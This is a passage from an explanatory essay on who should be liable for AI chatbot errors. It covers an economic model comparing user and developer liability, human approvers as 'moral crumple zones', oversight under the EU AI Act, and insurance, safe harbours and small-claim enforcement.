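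- Going ahead is worth V to the user. With probability q, conditions are bad, and going ahead causes harm H to others and costs the user d in reputation. Not going ahead is worth nothing and harms nobody.
- The AI system recommends whether to go ahead. It is reliable with probability p, and its recommendation is then correct. Otherwise it is hallucinating, and the recommendation is no better than a coin toss.
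- The user can pay k for a check, which exposes a hallucination with probability m.
- The developer can pay to raise p above its starting level. Users don't see this investment but predict it correctly.

Suppose first that the law makes the user pay for the harm. Let G = q(H + d) − V, which is the user's average loss from going ahead without any advice. If checks are cheap and effective enough to be worth making at all, the user stops checking favourable recommendations once p is above

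**(mG − k) / (mG − k + 2(1 − q)k)**

A graph in the paper uses V = 4, H = 20, d = 4, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2, which gives G = 3.2 and a threshold of about 89%. Below about 14%, the AI is too unreliable to be worth using. Between about 14% and 89%, the user checks its output.

If the developer pays for the harm instead, a user with these figures never checks, because the reputational risk alone is too small to justify it. But the developer now has a reason to improve the system. It has no such reason when users pay for the harm, because users can't see the improvement and won't pay extra for it. The table applies the paper's formulas to four cases. The total gain is the combined gain of the user and developer, minus the harm and the cost of improving the system.

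| Starting reliability | If the user pays | Total gain | If the developer pays | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nobody uses the AI | 0 | Nobody uses the AI | 0 |
| 50% | The user checks | 1.12 | Reliability rises to 63%, with no checks | 0.99 |
| 80% | The user checks | 2.04 | Reliability rises to 89%, with no checks | 2.19 |
| 90% | The user doesn't check | 2.36 | Reliability rises to 98%, with no checks | 2.60 |

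The best rule switches from user liability to developer liability at a starting reliability of about 65%, even though users who bore the loss would keep checking up to 89%. More generally, De Chiara and colleagues find that user liability can be better only where it leads to worthwhile checks. The case for developer liability gets stronger as the technology improves.

Some other results are less intuitive. Users who are better at checking can end up with a worse system, because the developer relies on them to catch errors. When the developer is liable, a user with a lot of reputation at stake may also avoid a useful AI system because they know they won't bother to check it.

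The model leaves out much of what the experiments found. It assumes that users know how reliable the AI is and check exactly when doing so is worth the effort, whereas people in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues checked no more often when the chatbot was wrong. Overconfident users would check too little under either rule, which seems to strengthen the case for making developers pay. The model also assumes that everyone harmed receives full compensation and that users pay for the AI, neither of which fits AI Overviews very well.

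One of its results suggests an alternative to making developers liable. If everyone could see how accurate a system was, users would pay more for a more accurate one, and making users liable would give both them and developers the right incentives. Publishing reliable error rates for particular tasks would bring the market closer to that level of transparency, but a professional's client or an accused publisher would still need someone to claim compensation from.

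### When the person who signs has no control

The law can hold the professional or institution that approves the output liable, instead of the provider. For example, a hospital could have a pharmacist review an AI-written leaflet about a drug, then publish it under the hospital's name. Patients who can't assess the drug's trials would then have a reason to trust the leaflet, and the hospital would have a reason to get it right. This is close to Hardwig's justification for relying on experts.

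The danger is that the approver is there mainly to take the blame. Elish (2019), an anthropologist, calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, many people blamed the operators, although a badly designed indicator light had led them to think an open valve was closed.

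Not everyone who takes the blame for an AI error is in this position. The lawyers who wrote the Mississippi filings could have looked up each case within minutes, and nobody forced them to file. The local lawyer in Delaware, who received the brief at the last minute, was closer to a crumple zone but could in principle have refused to sign.

Someone can only really approve a document if they have enough time to check it. If a civil servant has 40 AI-drafted pages to get through by the end of the day, and a proper check takes ten minutes a page, the work takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the department allows two hours, the civil servant can check only 12 pages, and their name on the other 28 gives the public no evidence that those pages are right.

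Time to check the output is useful only if the approver also has access to the sources, including the documents the AI used and any paywalled databases, and enough expertise to judge them. The approver must also be able to reject the output, or delay it for a day, without being penalized at work. An employee whose manager counts approvals per hour isn't really free to do that.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, as DFN (2026), the German research network, notes in a legal newsletter. The people overseeing a system must be able to override or disregard its output, and their employers must give them suitable training and authority. But the act doesn't set a minimum time for each decision, and most everyday chatbot answers fall outside the high-risk category.

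It is hard to tell from outside whether approval is genuine, because an approver who never rejects anything may have an excellent AI system or may not be reading the drafts. An employer could measure d directly by planting known errors among the drafts and counting how many the approver catches. If the approver misses most of them, the employer needs to change the job before blaming the approver.

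It usually makes sense for the institution to carry the main liability, because it chooses the AI system, sets the workload and decides how many people to hire. If only the employee is liable, the institution can save money by giving them too little time to check the AI's output. A professional who had the time and tools to check it but didn't should still face discipline.

In the Barcelona model, De Chiara and colleagues consider a rule under which users pay for harm unless they checked the AI's output, in which case the developer pays. This encourages checking, but for low-risk decisions users may check only to shift liability to the developer. Such pointless checks become more attractive as they get worse at finding errors, because a user who finds an error can no longer pass on the liability. A law that protects anyone who has "reviewed" the output could therefore reward careless review.

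### Objections to making providers liable

Google told the Munich court that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but the court noted that Google had offered no evidence. AI Mode was still answering questions in Germany three months later, when the Aachen doctor found the false statements. This is only weak evidence against Google's claim, because Google was appealing and removing a few sentences costs little. A company that had to compensate everyone for every wrong answer might well withdraw a free service, or offer it only in countries with milder laws.

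A more immediate worry is that providers will remove true statements. In the Munich case, Google submitted customer reviews that complained of undelivered subscriptions and unjustified reminders. The court held that Google had to prove the accusations and that reviews by unknown users didn't do so. This protects honest companies, but such reviews are often the early evidence against a real scam. A cautious provider might decline to summarise them, and some people would lose money that a warning could have saved.

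Readers could still find the reviews through ordinary links, which keep their protection. A provider might also reduce its risk by attributing complaints to the reviewers without adding its own "yes". The Berlin ruling somewhat supports staying close to the sources, but it concerned trademarks, and no court in these cases has ruled on an overview written that way.

Small providers have a stronger complaint, since one large claim could bankrupt them. The usual answer is insurance, which spreads rare, large losses over many companies. To use invented figures, if one answer in 100,000 caused a loss of $500, the average cost would be half a cent per answer, which many services could afford. They would need insurance for the rare loss of $2 million. An insurer could also charge less to a provider that tests its citations, but insurers need records of past claims to set prices, and there are still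 few of them.

A large company can take on the risk for its customers. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over the output of its AI software. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract users and commit the company to preventing infringements. A similar promise for factual errors would help a small business that builds its chatbot on a larger company's model, but it would probably cost more because factual errors are so varied.

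Lawmakers could also create a safe harbour, which protects a provider from some claims if it meets certain conditions. These might include testing each citation before display, publishing error rates and correcting a reported error within a few days. This would give small companies a clear target. It would also tempt every company to do only the minimum, so the conditions should depend on measured results where possible, such as the share of planted errors that the provider's test catches.

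A safe harbour based only on complaints would be weaker. The Aachen doctor learned of the false statements because a colleague happened to search for the doctor's name. A driver who misses an appeal deadline can complain only after losing the appeal.

Splitting liability equally between the user and the provider halves the provider's incentive to improve the AI and can remove the user's incentive to check it. With the figures from the Barcelona graph, a user who bears half of the harm never checks, however unreliable the AI is, because the remaining risk is too small to justify the effort. The user's share has to exceed about 51% before any checking is worthwhile. It may work better to divide liability by type of error, with the provider liable for misreporting a source and the user for supplying the wrong city.

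Many losses are too small to sue over. Moffatt waited more than a year for his C$650.88, and most people would have given up. If a wrong deadline costs 10,000 drivers $60 each, the total loss is $600,000, but none of them has much reason to hire a lawyer. A provider that expects no claims has no financial reason to fix the error, even if it is legally liable.

Consumer organisations can sometimes sue on behalf of everyone affected, and a regulator can fine a provider without waiting for a victim to come forward. Both need evidence, which is harder to collect for chatbots than for newspapers. LG Berlin II noted that Google's AI generates a new answer for each query, so a false answer may not appear again when someone checks. Pfitzer advises people to take screenshots showing the search terms, date and time, but a driver who trusted the answer would have had no reason to take one. Providers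 can record their systems' answers, and requiring them to keep those records for a limited time, with privacy safeguards, would make small claims much easier to prove.
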